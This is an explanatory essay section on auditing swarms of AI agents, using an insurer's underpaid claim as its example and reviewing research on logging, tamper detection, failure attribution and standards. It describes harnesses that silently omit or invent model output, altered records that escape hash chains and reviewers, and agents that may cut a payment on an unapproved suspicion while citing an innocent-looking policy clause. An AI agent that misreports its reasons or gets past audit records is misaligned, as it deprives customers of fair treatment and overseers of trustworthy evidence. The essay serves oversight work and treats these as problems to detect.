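Courts, insurers and examiners can hold a firm to account for its agents only if somebody can establish what the agents did. If an outsider can reconstruct and explain a swarm's work at a reasonable cost, firms no longer need to keep fixed workflows for the sake of auditability. If not, firms that need auditability may keep fixed workflows for a long time.

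### What a usable record contains

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. In the earlier example, one agent in the swarm noted that a roofing firm's invoices looked inflated, and others began reducing payments. Suppose a customer received $1,200 too little. A record that could explain this might contain the following.

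| Part of the record | Example | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Agent 311, with its model version and instructions | Which agent set the payment? |
| Origin and authority | Agent 40 started it to price roof damage; it may not send money | Who gave it the job, and what could it do? |
| Messages and other input | The claim, the policy and 62 shared notes | What information did it have? |
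| Actions | It opened two invoices and cut the payment by $1,200 | What did it do? |
| Link to earlier decisions | The cut rests on note 17, by agent 208 | Why did it do it? |

A good log can fill the first four rows. The last row is much harder to fill, because the harness can record that all 62 notes were in the agent's context but not which ones the agent relied on. The insurer could make agents cite the notes they use, much as Cursor made its agents refer to recorded design decisions, but that row would then be only as reliable as the agent's own account.

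A log can record thousands of events and still lack the one field an auditor needs. Suppose the insurer forbids reductions without a supervisor's approval, but its log has no field for approvals. Nobody can tell from the log whether the $1,200 reduction broke the rule. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third possible verdict, alongside compliance and violation.

Many organisations can't yet trace all their agents' actions to a human sponsor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% could do so across all their systems.

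### Who writes the record

The harness that runs the agents usually also writes the record of their work. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left some of the model's replies out of records that looked complete.

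A hash chain, a series of codes that exposes later changes to a record, doesn't solve this. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent text in 28 runs while it protected its record with a hash chain. The chain passed verification every time because the record was already wrong when the harness applied the chain.

Careful reading also misses many alterations to records. Three models read records of short runs and named the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of them. But when the researchers altered one item in a record, the model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones noticed only 49% of the alterations and raised false alarms on 5% of the clean records. A human panel noticed 37% and raised false alarms on 10%.

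Dai and colleagues got much better results with a second record, a ledger kept outside the harness at the points where it calls the model and acts on its surroundings. They compared the two records automatically. On one set of runs, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copy of the calls also matched the ledger exactly, so a provider could perhaps keep the second record.

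The gateway that every agent had to use in Anthropic's 1,000-agent Fermat run would be a natural place to keep a ledger for auditing a swarm. Keeping the ledger complete needn't get harder as the agents' organisation gets looser, although there is more to store.

Work that passes between firms needs evidence from both sides. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes that each firm's software sign what its agents release, and that both firms sign every handoff. A thief who stole the roofing company's signing key still couldn't fake an order from the insurer, because the insurer's signature would be missing. In a small live test, the evidence added about 5% to the time a task took. Although a signature proves who released an estimate, it doesn't prove that the estimate was fair.

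### Finding the agent and the step that went wrong

Even with a complete record, somebody has to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, labelling the "decisive error" in each run, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best automated methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

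Results have improved a lot since then. On the same benchmark, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the agent at fault with 72.3% accuracy and the faulty step with 52.7% accuracy. It maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, and traces their causes and effects. In one run, an agent fetched a correct table of successful films at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the table at step 16, and step 19 repeated the mistake in the final total. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

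Part of the progress comes from better models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models to find the failing step. They also found that small models often hold more information about the mistake than their answers show. Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14% of the shorter runs, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity found it in 48%.

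Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, traced errors with the older GPT-4o and got similar results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a different benchmark with fuller records.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
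| Deng and colleagues, same benchmark | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 on short runs (9 steps on average) | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 on longer runs (29 steps on average) | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Liao and colleagues, short runs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, longer runs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, runs with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

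The last row has the most impressive result, but it is probably the least realistic because a planted error gives a run a single clear cause. Chen and colleagues found that the quality of the record matters: accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17% when they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Letting the investigating agent rerun parts of the task raised accuracy only to 33%.

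The most useful evidence on the delegation ban is a remark in *CoEvo-RSI* (2026). The paper uses a benchmark of runs with planted errors, but leaves the single-agent runs out of its tests because finding the error in them is nearly a solved problem. If that also holds for real failures, a firm that forbids delegation can nearly always diagnose what went wrong in a run.

These methods have not been tried on anything like a large swarm. The longest runs in Liao and colleagues' test had 113 to 130 steps. *DCFA* says that its method, which Chen's benchmark didn't include, may become less reliable on extremely long or highly branching runs. The standard definition of a decisive error also assumes that agents act one at a time, which isn't true when thousands work at once.

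Some failures are also not the fault of any single agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that there can be several valid ways to attribute a failure. In the insurer's case, the agent that wrote the note may have been right about the invoices, and each agent that read it may have made a small leap from suspicion to a lower payment. Chen and colleagues blame a checking agent if it failed to catch a mistake it was assigned to catch. This rule is sensible, but it requires assigned roles, and a swarm may never have given any agent the job of checking.

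The underpaid customer doesn't necessarily need to know which agent made the mistake. The insurer can adequately explain the cut if it can establish that the reason was an unapproved suspicion about the roofer. Low accuracy in identifying the exact step where the mistake occurred is a bigger problem for the engineers who have to prevent it from happening again.

### Reading 2.7 million messages

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run produced 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens. At one message every 30 seconds, a person would need about 11 years of full-time work to read the messages. Reading all the output would take roughly 2,500 years. A model could read it once for about $1 million at Fable 5.2's price. However, the output would fill 130,000 of the largest context windows, which means many agents would have to share the reading, and people might want to audit those agents too.

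An auditor with a specific question can work backwards instead of reading everything, provided the record links each decision to the messages behind it. Suppose every decision rests on five earlier messages, each of those on five more, and so on. Going back three levels means reading 155 messages, which takes 78 minutes at the same speed, and going back five means reading 3,905, which takes about 33 hours.

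The length of the trail of messages behind a decision can determine whether the insurer keeps its workflow, and it matters much more than the size of the swarm. In the earlier example, the swarm earned an extra 80 cents a claim before the cost of disputes, customers disputed 1% of claims, and explaining a decision from the workflow's record cost $10. The insurer would switch to the swarm if explaining one of the swarm's decisions meant going through fewer than about 270 messages. So it would switch if the explanation usually lay three levels back, but keep its workflow if it lay five levels back. One note may also explain hundreds of payments, and the insurer would then have to trace it only once.

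An audit of a swarm depends on records that link each result to the work behind it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company used Codex to combine the most useful insights from different groups of agents and pass them on. An idea in the final proof may therefore have reached the group that used it through a summary of another group's work. Lean can check the proof without knowing where its ideas came from, but an auditor looking into a disputed payment would need to trace the decision to its source.

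Some influences on a swarm's work come from outside the run. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related problem, and a dispute over credit followed. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the question as whether researchers can safely use the leading developers' tools for unpublished work. Even a perfect log of the 88-hour run couldn't answer that question, because any influence from the pair's data would have come through training. A log of a fixed workflow that used the same model would have the same limitation.

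### Monitoring by people or by other agents

Davenport's case for limiting groups to about ten agents depends on the view that people must do the monitoring. The *Hearsay* results give this view little support for records, because people were worse than the models at noticing altered records, and an automatic comparison was better than both. People are still needed to decide whether a rule about a roofing firm is fair, but they can do that without reading every message.

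A Google DeepMind paper from September 2026 draws instead on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, and treats ease of monitoring as decisive. Ostrom found that long-lasting communities often arrange their work so that monitoring takes almost no effort. For example, when farmers take turns using an irrigation canal, the next farmer is already waiting at the gate and will notice if the current one takes too long.

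A swarm could copy this by making each agent check the work it receives before building on it. The agent has to read that work anyway, and every new agent is another checker, so the checking can grow with the group. A cap of ten would then be unnecessary.

The comparison doesn't solve the serious problem of harm to people outside the group. The waiting farmer loses water if the neighbour cheats, but no agent in the insurer's swarm loses anything when a customer is underpaid. Agents may therefore catch a miscalculated roof area that spoils their own work but let through an unfair rule that doesn't. The insurer would have to assign someone else to look for underpayments. It would also have to record the agents' checks so that an auditor could tell whether they had taken place.

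### Standards for identity and records

Standards for identifying agents are further along than standards for recording what they do. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted a draft called *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. NIST, the US federal standards agency, has started an initiative on agent standards and asked for comments on agent identity by April 2026. The law firm Pillsbury says this may lead to a demonstration project, but the initiative isn't binding.

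For records, the most complete proposal is by Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-refundable business-class ticket, after three companies' agents have handled the request. To show which agent was at fault, they propose four linked kinds of record:

- what the user asked for and approved
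- what each agent did
- who delegated what to whom, with what limits
- how permissions changed along the way

The service that carries out an action would keep its own record, so an auditor wouldn't have to rely on the agent's account. The design can't help if that service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude.

The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing, and it expires in March 2027. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for an IETF session to form a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined on 6 July. Another IETF draft links tamper-evident agent records to the logging article of the EU AI Act, but *AUDITA* (2026) points out that this draft provides for only one writer and doesn't trace where a decision came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no benchmark that covers the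 whole chain from evidence to result.

No auditor or supervisor appears to have said publicly that it accepts records from self-organising agents as sufficient evidence. US examiners ask banks whether they can audit their agents but haven't said what answer would be good enough for a swarm. A bank that deploys one therefore risks spending heavily on records that its examiner rejects. This uncertainty favours fixed workflows even if the technology for swarms is ready, though a single well-publicised acceptance could remove much of the uncertainty.

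### Free agents inside fixed steps

A firm can also fix the steps of a process in code and let a group of agents decide how to do each one. In the insurer's five-step process, the group in step four would receive the claim, the policy and the results of the coverage and fraud checks. It would have to return a payment, a list of deductions and the policy clause that justifies each deduction. Code outside the group would save the group's inputs and outputs, check that the clauses exist, and start step five.

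This preserves much of what examiners ask for. Every claim still gets a fraud check, every step still has an owner, and a reviewer can usually tell which step produced a wrong payment by comparing the saved inputs and outputs. It also puts the audit at boundaries, where the evidence is strongest because outside ledgers, joint signatures and service records all work there.

The insurer gives up certainty about why the agents within a step decided as they did. Agents in step four might cut a payment because of the note about the roofer, then cite a clause that limits payments to reasonable repair costs, and everything at the boundary would look correct. To detect this, the insurer could rerun a sample of claims with the roofer's name changed and see whether the payments rise. It would have to run each claim several times, because the agents' answers vary even when the claim is unchanged.

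It could also give every claim a separate group with no shared notes, so that a rule couldn't spread from one claim to the next. The agents would then miss fraud that shows up only across many claims. A sixth step could look for such patterns and propose rules for an employee to approve or reject.

The agents also lose the freedom to change the process. The group in step four may discover that the roof was leaking before the storm, which means the coverage decision in step two was wrong. But the group can't reopen that decision unless somebody has programmed a way to return to step two.

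How much protection remains depends on the size of the steps. A design with fifty small steps is close to an ordinary fixed workflow, but if one step covers the whole job, the design is a swarm with a record only of what went in and what came out. An auditor would learn very little from a group of agents that reads 30,000 pages about a collapsed warehouse and returns a single figure, even though that step has a clear boundary. Competition may therefore lead firms to merge steps rather than abandon the process. If agents settle more claims correctly when they handle coverage, fraud and payment together, an insurer has a reason to merge those three steps into one, and it could still tell its examiner that it uses a fixed workflow.
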